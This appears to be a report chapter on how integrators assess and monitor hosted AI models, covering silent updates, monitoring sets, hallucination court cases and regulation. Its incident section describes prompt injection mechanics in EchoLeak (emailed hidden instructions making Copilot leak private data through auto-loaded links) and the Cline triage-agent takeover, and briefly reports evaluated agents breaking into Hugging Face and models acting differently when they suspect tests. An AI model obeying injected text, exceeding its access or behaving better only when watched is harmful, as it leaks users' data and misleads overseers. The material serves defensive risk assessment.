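Other changes are accidental. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that faults in its infrastructure had degraded some of Claude's answers that August and September. Chauvin and colleagues note that the faults went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Most requests still worked normally, so a customer who asked one test question a day could easily have missed the problem.

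A service can also disappear. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September. Two integrators using the same model could therefore have had deadlines almost five months apart. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under terms that restrict competing products. Customers of unofficial resellers run a greater risk of losing access, since four of the 17 resellers that Zhang and colleagues identified had already closed.

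### What fixing a model version guarantees

Many providers let customers request a specific version of a model instead of a general name that the provider reassigns to newer versions. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten successive releases over 19 months. An integrator that requests a specific version avoids this kind of change, but not most other kinds.

| Cause of a change | Does fixing the version prevent it? |
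|---|---|
| The provider moves a general name to a newer model | Yes |
| The provider changes its filters or hidden instructions | Not necessarily |
| The host has a fault or changes its hardware or software | No |
| The integrator moves to a host that quantises the model differently | No |
| The provider retires the version | No, but there is usually a date to plan for |

Abraham and Bucknall examined nine providers. All offered versioned names, but only five documented a version that customers could pin, and only two published a list of which version each general name currently referred to. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model they were using was the one described in its safety documents. One person did the scoring and a co-author checked the evidence, so individual scores may be debatable, but they searched specifically for exceptions to the finding about verification.

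Better proof of which model is running is technically possible. Replicate, a hosting company, labels each deployment with a code calculated from its contents, so customers can return to the same one later. Cai and colleagues also tested secure hardware that can certify which model it is running. With 64 simultaneous requests, the hardware reduced the number of tokens processed per second by less than 3%. The provider would have to agree to use this hardware, and customers would have to trust its maker.

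### Setting up a monitoring set

A monitoring set is a fixed group of test cases that an integrator runs repeatedly to find out whether its system has become worse. For the furniture retailer's assistant, it could work as follows:

1. Choose 200 cases from the original accuracy test. Freeze the documents and instructions that go with them, so that a change in the results points to the service. Keep the cases private, and send them through the same account as customers' questions.
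2. Run the whole set ten times at the start. This shows how much the results vary when nothing has changed.
3. Choose an alert threshold, and calculate how often it will cause false alarms.
4. Run the set every week, and whenever the provider announces a change or a cheap change detector raises an alarm.
5. If the number of errors reaches the threshold, run the set again immediately. If it does so again, treat the change as real.
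6. Switch to a fallback that has already passed the tests, such as an older version, another model or the shop's staff. Then look for the cause and tell the provider.

Suppose the assistant normally gets 4% of the cases wrong, or eight out of 200, and the alert threshold is 15 errors. If errors are independent, the binomial distribution gives these results:

| | Alert after one run | Alert only if a second run confirms it |
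|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false alarm each week | 1.5% | 0.02% |
| Expected false alarms a year | 0.8 | 0.01 |
| Chance of noticing in one week that the error rate has doubled to 8% | 64% | 41% |
| Chance of noticing within four weeks | 98% | 88% |

The confirmed alert is probably better for the retailer, because staff may start ignoring a system that raises false alarms. The insurer's errors cost far more, so it might prefer to investigate after a single run. Neither would reliably notice a small change, such as a rise from 4% to 5%, without many more cases.

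Some failures warrant investigation after a single occurrence. For example, if the test set includes prompt injection attempts that the assistant has always resisted, the integrator should investigate the first one that succeeds.

The integrator should also record what kind of response each case gets. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of cases that move between outcomes such as answering, declining and passing the question to a person. If the assistant suddenly declines 40 questions instead of ten, its error rate might fall while customers get less help. This measure misses answers that change from right to wrong, so the integrator also has to check accuracy. *RADE* also recommends testing each update on fresh cases, since a fixed set gradually stops resembling what customers ask.

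Before testing a live model, the integrator should read the provider's terms. Six of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall examined had terms that restricted benchmarking or could be read as restricting it. Most of these clauses target competitors, but Cohere's mentions benchmarking explicitly, so its customers would be wise to get written permission.

### Whether querying is enough

Auditors have black-box access when they can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that a rigorous audit needs two further kinds of access. White-box access covers the model's parameters and internal calculations. It lets auditors search for harmful inputs far more efficiently, investigate why failures happen, and train the model further to check for dangerous abilities that it doesn't normally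 display. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about the model's development, such as its training data, its documentation and the developer's test results.

The main objection to giving auditors deeper access is confidentiality. A leaked copy of the parameters could cost a provider much of its investment in the model, and nobody could undo the leak. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and notes that it avoids some of the risks of deeper access. It also argues that black-box results are sure to reflect how the system behaves in practice, but this is true only if the provider handles the auditor's requests like everyone else's and doesn't change the service afterwards.

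Casper and colleagues answer that auditors do not need their own copy of the parameters. Auditors could work through a restricted interface or on the provider's premises, under a legal duty of confidentiality. This deals with much of the objection for a few specialist auditors, but a provider could hardly offer the same arrangement to thousands of integrators.

How much access an assessor needs depends on the failure being assessed. Queries are enough to estimate how often the furniture assistant misstates the returns policy, and access to the model's parameters would add little. Queries provide much weaker evidence about rare inputs that an attacker might find. Most integrators could not use white-box access, so they would gain more from the provider's test results and advance notice of changes.

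A model may behave differently if it suspects a test. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that models can suspect they are being tested, but its finding concerned alignment evaluations, not tests of accuracy or prompt injection. Alignment evaluations check whether a model acts on goals its developers did not intend, and a model that suspects one might behave better than usual. A tester's question about returning a sofa looks much like a customer's, particularly if the tester copied it from a real email.

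## Court cases, incident records and disclosed vulnerabilities

Courts and customers have made companies and lawyers pay for false answers from AI, usually small amounts but occasionally very large ones. There is much less public evidence that prompt injection has harmed anyone, although researchers have found serious flaws in popular products. An assessor can use these records to learn how systems fail and who bears the losses, but not to estimate how often a system will fail, because nobody knows how many times people used AI without trouble or how many failures went unnoticed.

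### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto, and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced price within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after the trip.

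Moffatt bought tickets in both directions, applied within a week and spent about three months exchanging emails with the airline. In February 2023, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but did not offer the refund. Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) sets out the airline's arguments and why they failed:

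- Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal replied that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.
- Air Canada pointed out that the correct policy was on another page. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the website more than another, or check one against the other.
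- Air Canada relied on its contract terms but did not submit a copy of them, so the tribunal disregarded them.

The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was wrong or misleading, that it had made the statement carelessly, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, consisting of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. (It made two $10 mistakes in its addition. By its own method, the damages should have been $670.88.)

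The main lesson for deployers is that blaming the chatbot is a poor defence. If the furniture retailer's assistant invents a 60-day return period, having the correct period on its returns page is unlikely to help the retailer much. But the tribunal applied a standard of reasonable care, so it did not make companies liable for every wrong answer. Air Canada offered no evidence about how its chatbot worked or how anyone had tested it. A retailer with records of accuracy tests and monitoring could at least argue that it had been careful, though those records might hurt its case if they showed that it knew about the error and didn't fix it.

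The ruling in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* has less legal weight than its fame suggests. Business Law Today notes that it is not a court decision, and Hedley (2024), in a message to other legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem superficially. The ruling also doesn't address whether a deployer could recover its loss from the chatbot's supplier.

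Nobody established that the chatbot in Moffatt used a language model, though people often cite the case as an example of hallucination. The conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and an employee could have scripted the wrong answer. The case is still good evidence about liability because the tribunal's reasoning would apply equally to a language model, but it can't be used to estimate how often models hallucinate.

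### Who pays for false citations

In October 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, under a contract worth about 440,000 Australian dollars. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, had noticed that the report cited works that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte repaid the final instalment and issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of GPT-4o. The department said that the recommendations had not changed.

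The department had licensed the AI tools and hosted them in its own Microsoft cloud account. Deloitte still repaid the money, because it had sold the department a finished report and was responsible for checking it. Consultants that use a client's AI system should therefore assume that they remain responsible for the result unless the contract provides otherwise.

US courts took a similar view of lawyers in 2026. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, describes several of the main rulings:

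| Case | Court and date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fletcher v. Experian | Fifth Circuit, February 2026 | The lawyer had to pay $2,500 |
| Couvrette v. Wisnovsky | Federal court in Oregon, December 2025 and March 2026 | Penalties and costs of $110,204.38 |
| Lnu v. Blanche | Ninth Circuit, June 2026 | $2,500 for each lawyer, a six-month suspension from practice before the court, and two years in which the firm must certify its filings |

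The lawyers' behaviour afterwards affected the penalties. In Couvrette, they deleted the invented cases but kept the legal claims those cases had supported, and the court called this a coverup. In Fletcher and Lnu, the judges wrote that more candour would or might have led to lighter sanctions. An integrator's incident response plan should therefore cover who tells the people affected, and how soon.

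United States v. Farris is the most relevant ruling for anyone buying a specialist product. The lawyer had used CoCounsel, a legal research tool from Westlaw. In April 2026, the Sixth Circuit warned that the risk of errors remains even when a trusted legal technology company supplies the tool. The lawyer still had a duty to check the tool's output.

The loss can also go beyond the fine. According to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*, a federal judge in a Massachusetts insurance case ordered the plaintiffs' California lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs and barred the lawyer from representing them, so they needed a new one.

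These rulings all concern a lawyer's duties to the court and the other side. They leave open whether the lawyer could sue the company that made the tool, which would depend largely on the contract between them.

### Counting the court cases

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains the best-known list of court cases involving AI hallucinations. It had 2,334 entries in November 2026, when Robert interviewed him for *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Charlotin finds cases through tips and targeted searches and uses software to extract and label the details.

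Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, usually false citations. It leaves out mere allegations of hallucination but includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI, which Charlotin describes as a judgement call. An entry can record a warning or a punishment.

Vaquill analysed the list in October 2026, when it had 2,184 entries, including 1,492 from the United States. Of the US entries, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Only 116 of those 587 led to a professional sanction. Sums of money appeared in 158 entries, with a median of $3,000. The largest was $110,204.38 in Couvrette, about 37 times the median, so an assessor who used the median as the typical loss would greatly underestimate the possible loss.

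The list is a poor guide to which tools are safest. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reported that the people responsible had most often used chatbots. But by Vaquill's count, only 117 of the 587 entries involving US lawyers name a tool. About 57 of these mention ChatGPT or a GPT model, and 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers. ChatGPT probably has far more users than any legal product, so it could lead the list even if it made fewer errors per question.

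The number of cases seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth, up to late November. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools for the decline, and thinks there aren't many cases overall.

Part of the fall may disappear as he finds more cases. The list grew by 150 entries between 10 October and 23 November, but at most 117 of them were from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 were older cases he had just added. The counts for the newest quarters will probably grow in the same way. Lawyers may also be checking citations more carefully now that courts punish false ones, which would reduce the number of cases even if the models had not improved.

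Other lists use different criteria for including cases. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, counts 100 suspected and confirmed cases in the UK. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted cases involving any problem with AI tools and found at least 25 in England and Wales in 2026 alone, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). One involved a police officer who had asked Microsoft's Copilot for a victim's statement that would "make a judge or reader weep". The judges condemned this, but it was not a hallucination.

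A list of AI incidents can also include cases that don't belong on it. In December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious citations in a lawyer's brief. The lawyer denied using generative AI to write that part, and the court did not determine the citations' source. The research firm Axis Intelligence nevertheless included the case in a tracker of 48 AI incidents, according to Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026). The denial doesn't rule out AI use, so the tracker should have listed the cause as "unknown".

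### EchoLeak and the difference between a flaw and an attack

For prompt injection, the most important distinction is between flaws that researchers demonstrate and attacks on real victims. EchoLeak, which the security company Aim Security made public in June 2025, is a flaw that researchers demonstrated. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Word and Microsoft's other office software.

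An outsider could email hidden instructions to an employee, who didn't have to open the email for the attack to work. When the employee later asked Copilot a question on a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email along with the company's private files. The instructions could make Copilot put private information in a link in its answer, and the employee's software would send that information out by loading the link automatically. Anything Copilot could read for that employee was at risk, including emails, documents and chat messages.

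Besides the model, the attack depended on the retrieval layer, which put a stranger's text next to private data, and the user interface, through which the data could leave. Microsoft controlled both layers and fixed the flaw on its own servers without customers having to do anything. Customers could have limited the damage beforehand by restricting which files Copilot could read, but they could not have repaired the flaw themselves.

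Microsoft rated the flaw critical and said that no customer had been affected, and no public evidence contradicts this. EchoLeak therefore shows that this kind of theft was possible in a leading product, but it should not be counted as an incident that harmed people.

The company behind Cline, an AI coding assistant, used an AI agent to sort the problem reports that anyone could submit to its public code repository. On 9 February 2026, the security researcher Adnan Khan published a flaw that let an attacker take control of the agent through the text of a report, and potentially obtain the credentials Cline used to release software. Eight days later, somebody used a stolen credential to release a tampered version of Cline's command-line tool. Khan concluded that the thief had found and copied his demonstration.

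The tampered version was available for about eight hours and had roughly 4,000 downloads. It installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on users' computers without their permission. The harm was slight because OpenClaw is not malicious, but the attacker could have installed something much worse. As this case also shows, a company may have little time to respond after a flaw becomes public.

Two other incidents in 2026 had real victims but were not prompt injections. Claw Times reported that attackers used Claude to help them break into Mexican government agencies and exposed about 150 gigabytes of tax and voter data. In July, OpenAI agents undergoing evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems with no human attacker involved, according to *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Apps Flags Five Attack Classes* (Cross, 2026). These incidents are good evidence that AI can carry out attacks, but they are little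 evidence of whether a retailer's assistant will obey a stranger's email, so an assessor should exclude them when estimating that risk.

### Why security specialists and incident counts disagree

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, publishes a list of the ten most serious security risks in applications built on language models. The latest edition, released in August (OWASP, 2026), ranks prompt injection first and misinformation, which includes hallucination, seventh.

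Earlier editions of OWASP's ranking relied on the judgement of practitioners. For this one, according to the security company ReversingLabs, OWASP also gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Software sorted 6,639 incidents into categories, and the other 14% had too little detail to sort. The practitioners' vote counted for three-quarters of the final ranking and the incidents for one-quarter, because OWASP did not want a single unusual year of data to override the vote.

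Practitioners voted prompt injection the top risk, but it would not have made the top ten in a ranking based on incident data alone. They placed misinformation near the bottom, although it ranked near the top in the incident data. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) describes this difference as the widest gap on the list.

The published weights don't fully explain the result. Prompt injection was first in the vote and 11th or lower in the incidents, so a weighted average of its ranks would be at least 3.5 (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11). Sensitive information disclosure finished second, and Invicti reports that the vote and the data fully agreed on it. If it was second in both, its average would be 2, and it would have finished above prompt injection. OWASP must have combined the vote and the data in some other way, perhaps by using each risk's share of the vote. An assessor should not convert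 ranks on the list into likelihoods.

Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, quotes the OWASP report's explanation for the low count: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This could be true, but at least three other explanations fit the same count. The table shows four hypothetical scenarios, each with five published incidents.

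| Explanation | Attempts | Successful attacks | Attacks somebody notices | Published incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong defences | 100,000 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Few attackers | 100 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Poor detection | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 5 |
| Companies keep quiet | 10,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 5 |

The last two worlds have 100 times as many successful attacks as the first two, but someone using only a public database could not tell them apart.

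The evidence for strong defences is weak. In laboratory tests, attackers who adapted beat most published defences, and attacks on some widely used models succeeded in a third or more of cases. Steve Wilson, who co-chairs the OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving faster than models are learning to detect them, which makes good defences an unlikely explanation for the low incident count. OWASP's explanation is more plausible if the defences limit what a system can do, such as by keeping an assistant away from private data. But OWASP attributes the effect to mature security teams, which many integrators don't have. If attackers were trying often, those integrators should be having many incidents.

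A shortage of attackers is plausible, because criminals can still steal passwords with ordinary fraudulent emails and may see no reason to learn a new method. This would reassure an integrator only for a while, since the number of attackers can change quickly, as Cline found. A good technical limit on an agent's powers keeps working when more attackers arrive.

Poor detection probably matters too. The recruiter with the doctored CV had no reason to suspect anything, and attackers in Gray Swan's competition often kept the model's reply from revealing the attack. Stealing a document this way leaves the original in place, so its owner may never learn that someone else has a copy.

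Some evidence suggests that companies keep incidents to themselves. Cross cites an October 2026 survey of 501 US technology and security professionals, in which most companies deploying agents reported a security incident involving one. IRONSCALES, which ran the survey, sells email security, and an "incident involving an agent" need not be an injection or have harmed anyone. Still, the answers suggest far more incidents than the public databases contain. Reporting laws may not close the gap soon. According to *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is* (Constantin, 2026), Europe's newest reporting duty, which began in September 2026, is aimed at other problems.

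OWASP's categories could also reduce the count of prompt injections, because an incident's cause can fall in one category and its result in another. EchoLeak began with an injected instruction and would have ended with leaked data, so classification software might reasonably file it under either prompt injection or sensitive information disclosure. If the software often sorts by result, prompt injection will look rarer than it is. An assessor could check this by reading a sample of the leaks and counting how many began with an injected instruction.

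I don't think the low incident count is a good reason to rank prompt injection low, and I don't think OWASP has shown why the count is low. Strong defences, few attackers and poor detection probably all contribute, but nobody knows how much each contributes. An integrator can learn more about its own system by counting the suspicious instructions in incoming emails, which shows whether anyone is trying to attack it, and by running harmless test attacks. If its monitoring detects only 3 of 20 successful tests, an empty incident log is weak evidence that the system is safe.

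The high count for misinformation needs similar care, because some false answers are unusually easy to discover. In a court case, the opposing lawyer has a strong reason to check citations, the judge writes about any false ones, and the court publishes the decision. A false answer about a lamp gets none of this attention. OWASP's category is also broader than hallucination, since it includes misleading output caused by ambiguous questions and biased data. The record is still good evidence that false output often causes trouble in practice, and that the practitioners who voted underrated it.

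### Why incident records cannot give a rate

Incident records alone can't give a failure rate, because they include only some of the failures and don't show how many times a system could have failed. Charlotin's list has 376 cases for the third quarter of 2026. That would be about 0.4% of the court filings prepared with AI that quarter if there were 100,000 of them, or about 0.004% if there were 10 million. Nobody knows which figure is closer, and neither would include the false citations that courts missed.

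Trends have the same weakness. Vaquill counted 14 US entries involving lawyers in 2024 and 207 in 2025, almost 15 times as many. More lawyers may have started using AI, the same number may have used it more often, or judges and opponents may have begun to look for false citations. Any of these changes could raise the count even if the models became more accurate.

Comparisons between products also need to account for how much each one is used. If one assistant has been involved in 20 incidents and another in two, the first may still be safer if it has 100 times as many users. Products with many users also attract more journalists and security researchers, who find more of their faults.

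A deployer can estimate how often its own system gives false answers, because it can log every answer and check a random sample. Suppose a retailer's assistant gives 10,000 answers a year and the retailer receives six complaints about false ones. The complaints alone would suggest an error rate of 0.06%. But if 4% of the answers in a random sample are false, the assistant gave about 400 false answers that year, and customers complained about only 1.5% of them. The complaints are still useful for learning which errors cost customers money.

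Outside incidents are more useful for estimating severity and for finding failures the company had not thought of. For each case, an assessor can ask whether the same events could happen in the company's own system. The retailer's assistant makes statements about refunds, as Air Canada's chatbot did, but it doesn't write court filings. If it also reads emails from strangers and displays links, the retailer should check whether a leak like EchoLeak is possible, even though nobody has reported one at a furniture retailer.

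## What assessors are told to do and what surveys find they do

Companies that build high-risk AI systems for the EU market will have to test them and judge the remaining risk acceptable, even if they can't see inside the model. Voluntary frameworks recommend similar work for other organisations. Most British financial firms in a 2026 survey relied mainly on their suppliers' assurances, and only about a quarter said they understood their suppliers' AI in depth. None of the surveys measured whether firms that check more suffer less harm.

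### The main instructions compared

The table covers three parts of the EU AI Act, two voluntary frameworks and one set of rules for banks. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is guidance for any organisation, and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley adapted it for general-purpose models. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks.

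| Instruction | Binding? | Evidence it accepts | If the model provider refuses information |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 9 and 15, for builders of high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 for sensitive uses | Tests against measures and thresholds chosen in advance | No exception: the builder must still judge the risk acceptable |
| AI Act, Article 26, for deployers of high-risk systems | Yes, from the same date | The system's instructions and the deployer's own monitoring | Not covered, but the deployer must stop using a system it has reason to think is dangerous |
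| AI Act, Article 27, for public bodies and some others | Yes, from the same date | The system's instructions and facts about how the deployer will use it | Not covered |
| NIST framework | No | Measurements suited to the use, with a record of what nobody could measure | Stop if the risk is unacceptable |
| Berkeley profile | No | Tests by whichever company is best placed to run them | Keep tracking the risk without a measurement |
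| PRA principles | Not law, but supervisors expect banks to follow them | The supplier's validation, plus checks on the bank's own results | The bank remains responsible |

### What the AI Act asks of builders

A software firm that uses Claude to build a tool for ranking job applicants is putting it to a high-risk use under the EU AI Act, so Articles 9 and 15 of the Act will apply to the firm from 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The current wording is in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

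Article 9 requires the firm to identify the tool's risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them, reduce them, and repeat this process for as long as the tool is in use. The firm must first remove or reduce risks through the tool's design, as far as is technically feasible. It must then add controls for the risks it cannot eliminate, and give employers information and, where appropriate, training. Finally, it must judge that the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk are acceptable. The article gives no figure for "acceptable", so two careful firms could reach different conclusions about the same tool.

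Article 9 covers only risks that the builder can reasonably reduce through the system's development or design, or by providing technical information. A firm can reduce the risk of hallucination by, for example, making the tool quote the CV or pass doubtful cases to a person. It would therefore have a weak argument that hallucination is outside its control because it originates in Anthropic's model.

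The firm also has to test the tool before selling it, using measures and probability thresholds set in advance. It might decide, for example, that no more than 1% of the tool's CV summaries may contain a material error. By the rule of three, finding no such errors in 300 randomly chosen summaries would be just enough to show with 95% confidence that the tool meets that threshold. Setting the threshold first prevents the firm from finding a 3% error rate and then deciding that 3% is acceptable.

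Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, and the instructions for use must state how accurate the system is. The recruitment firm will therefore have to give employers an accuracy figure, although Annex XII doesn't require Anthropic to give the firm one. The firm would have to measure accuracy itself even if Anthropic did supply a figure, because employers need one for the whole tool and not just the model. The firm also needs to watch for drift, since the tool must stay accurate after launch.

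Article 15 requires resilience against outsiders who try to change a system's output by exploiting its vulnerabilities. This describes an applicant who hides an instruction in a CV, although the article doesn't mention prompt injection by name. The safeguards have to be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, so the firm does not have to prevent every attack, which nobody can do with current models. But testing a filter only against fixed attacks would be poor evidence of resilience.

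### What the AI Act asks of deployers

An employer that buys the recruitment tool has lighter duties. Under Article 26, it must follow the instructions, monitor the tool, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the tool endangers health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must stop using the tool and inform the supplier and the authorities. Article 26 doesn't require the employer to test the tool or find out how the model works.

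The employer can use the builder's duties to decide what to ask for. The tool's instructions must state its accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could reduce it. If they give no accuracy figure, the employer has good reason to doubt that the builder complied with the rest of the Act.

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. It applies mainly to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must describe who the system could harm and how, who will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They must also take account of the information supplied with the system, so if that information lacks detail, the assessment probably will too. In similar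 cases, a deployer can reuse an earlier assessment or one by the system's provider.

The Act treats banks and insurers that comply with EU financial rules on internal governance as having met the monitoring duty in Article 26. A bank that builds its own high-risk system must still have the risk management system described in Article 9, but can combine it with its existing procedures.

None of these four articles applies to the furniture retailer's assistant, which is not high-risk.

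### The NIST and Berkeley guidance

The NIST framework divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Three of its categories concern outside suppliers. Under these, an organisation should have policies for third-party software and data, map the risks of every component, and manage the risks that third parties bring. The framework warns that a supplier may measure risk differently from the organisation using its product, and may not be open about its methods.

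In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI that covers hallucination, which it calls "confabulation", and both direct and indirect prompt injection. The profile also advises organisations to plan for the failure of a supplier's AI, if necessary by going back to manual work, and they can do this without knowing how the model works internally.

The Berkeley guidance is more explicit about who should do what. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that an organisation take on a task if it has enough information or ability to act constructively, or substantially more than others in the supply chain. Under this principle, Anthropic would check the training data for planted examples, the recruitment firm would test the tool on realistic CVs, and the employer would monitor whether its recruiters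 overrule bad rankings.

This division of labour is sensible, but it fails if the best-placed company doesn't do its share. The profile is voluntary, so the recruitment firm cannot use it to make Anthropic test anything or share the results. An integrator could also misuse the principle by claiming that it lacks the ability to test. Barrett and colleagues partly close this loophole by extending the principle to organisations that have the opportunity to develop that ability.

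Their most useful advice for someone who cannot see inside a model is to track important risks even when nobody can measure them yet. The recruitment firm, for example, cannot rule out a backdoor in a hosted model. If it left that risk out of its register, the tool would look safer than one whose assessor had listed it. The firm should instead list the risk and record that it has no measurement, why it has none, and what limits the damage.

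Neither framework requires an organisation to abandon a model just because its provider withholds information. But Barrett and colleagues repeat NIST's rule that if a system poses unacceptable risks, an organisation should safely halt work on it, and its use, until it has the risks under control. The organisation has to decide when missing information makes a risk unacceptable, and it may be reluctant to reach that conclusion after paying for the system.

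### What financial supervisors expect

The PRA's 2023 principles on managing model risk apply to all kinds of models, but the regulators deliberately included factors relevant to AI after firms raised concerns about third-party models and data, according to Financial Institutions News' *BoE and PRA respond on AI in financial services*. The PRA expects a bank to satisfy itself that a supplier's model has met the bank's own validation standards, and to check the model's performance against the bank's own results. A bank that can't get the supplier's validation evidence would probably have to produce its own or restrict how it uses the model.

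These expectations may have changed recently. Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) reported in April that the PRA planned refinements during 2026 and that firms wanted practical guidance and closer scrutiny of third-party models.

Other British officials share this concern about suppliers. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, Tom Mutton of the Bank of England told MPs he was concerned about opaque models and how well managers understand them, perhaps particularly when the models come from third parties. Banking Dive reports that a review for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers, concluded that firms need to pay particular attention to their dependence on model providers.

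### What financial firms report doing

The best recent evidence of practice is the fourth survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, published as *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2026). According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full survey.

Third parties supplied 39% of the AI systems that firms reported, but 53% of those the firms considered highly material, compared with 35% in the 2024 survey.

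Only 24% of firms said they understood third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on suppliers' assurances, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) that draws on the Financial Times. If both figures describe the same firms, at least 5% claimed a deep understanding while relying mainly on those assurances. A firm's claim to understand a system is therefore weak evidence that it has tested the system.

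Of the firms that completed the full survey, 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and about half reported periodic reviews. DIGIT also reports that 34% of respondents named limited transparency as a major constraint on using third-party AI. Many firms seem to lack a deep understanding of their suppliers' systems but not to see this as a serious obstacle to buying them.

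Most firms limited what their agents could do. While 80% had deployed agents, only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for sensitive actions such as starting payments. Such limits reduce the harm from both hallucination and prompt injection, and a firm can impose them without the provider's help.

These percentages are less precise than they look. If the 24% refers to the 105 firms that completed the full survey, it represents about 25 firms, and the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points even for a random sample. The sample was not random, and firms with well-organised AI teams may have been more willing to answer a long survey, in which case practice across all firms would be worse than the survey suggests.

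Comparisons over time are also risky. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reported that nearly half of the AI users in the 2024 survey of 118 firms had only a "partial understanding" of their AI. That question covered all the AI a firm used, but the 24% covers only third-party systems, so the two figures do not show whether understanding has improved. The regulators also warn that the surveys differed in respondents and scope.

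Computer Weekly's *Two-thirds of finance firms use suppliers for AI agent development* reports that two-thirds of more than 1,000 respondents worked with outside partners for AI expertise and cloud platforms. Capgemini, which ran the survey, sells services of this kind. The finding supports the view that relying on suppliers is normal, but it doesn't show how firms check them.

### Models that nobody has to buy

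Surveys of suppliers can miss open-weight models, because a company can download one without signing a contract or paying its developer. A November 2026 report by the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China examines how American companies use Chinese open-weight models. The committees' chairs, both Republicans, present it as a warning about dependence on China, so it is one party's account and argues for particular policies. Its facts about individual companies come largely from the companies' own documents and briefings, so they are stronger evidence than its forecasts.

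IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and that one of them handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. An error rate of one in 1,000 would mean 80 faulty exchanges a day. DoorDash, a food delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and spent at least $5,000 on each. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so nobody could detect this use from the developers' sales.

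DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, though it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. An assessor should ask for this kind of estimate, because a plan to stop using a faulty model is of little use if replacing it takes half a year.

The most relevant case for buyers is Cursor, a coding product made by Anysphere. Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but this became public only after an independent developer identified the original model. Until then, a customer assessing Cursor could not have looked up that model's known faults.

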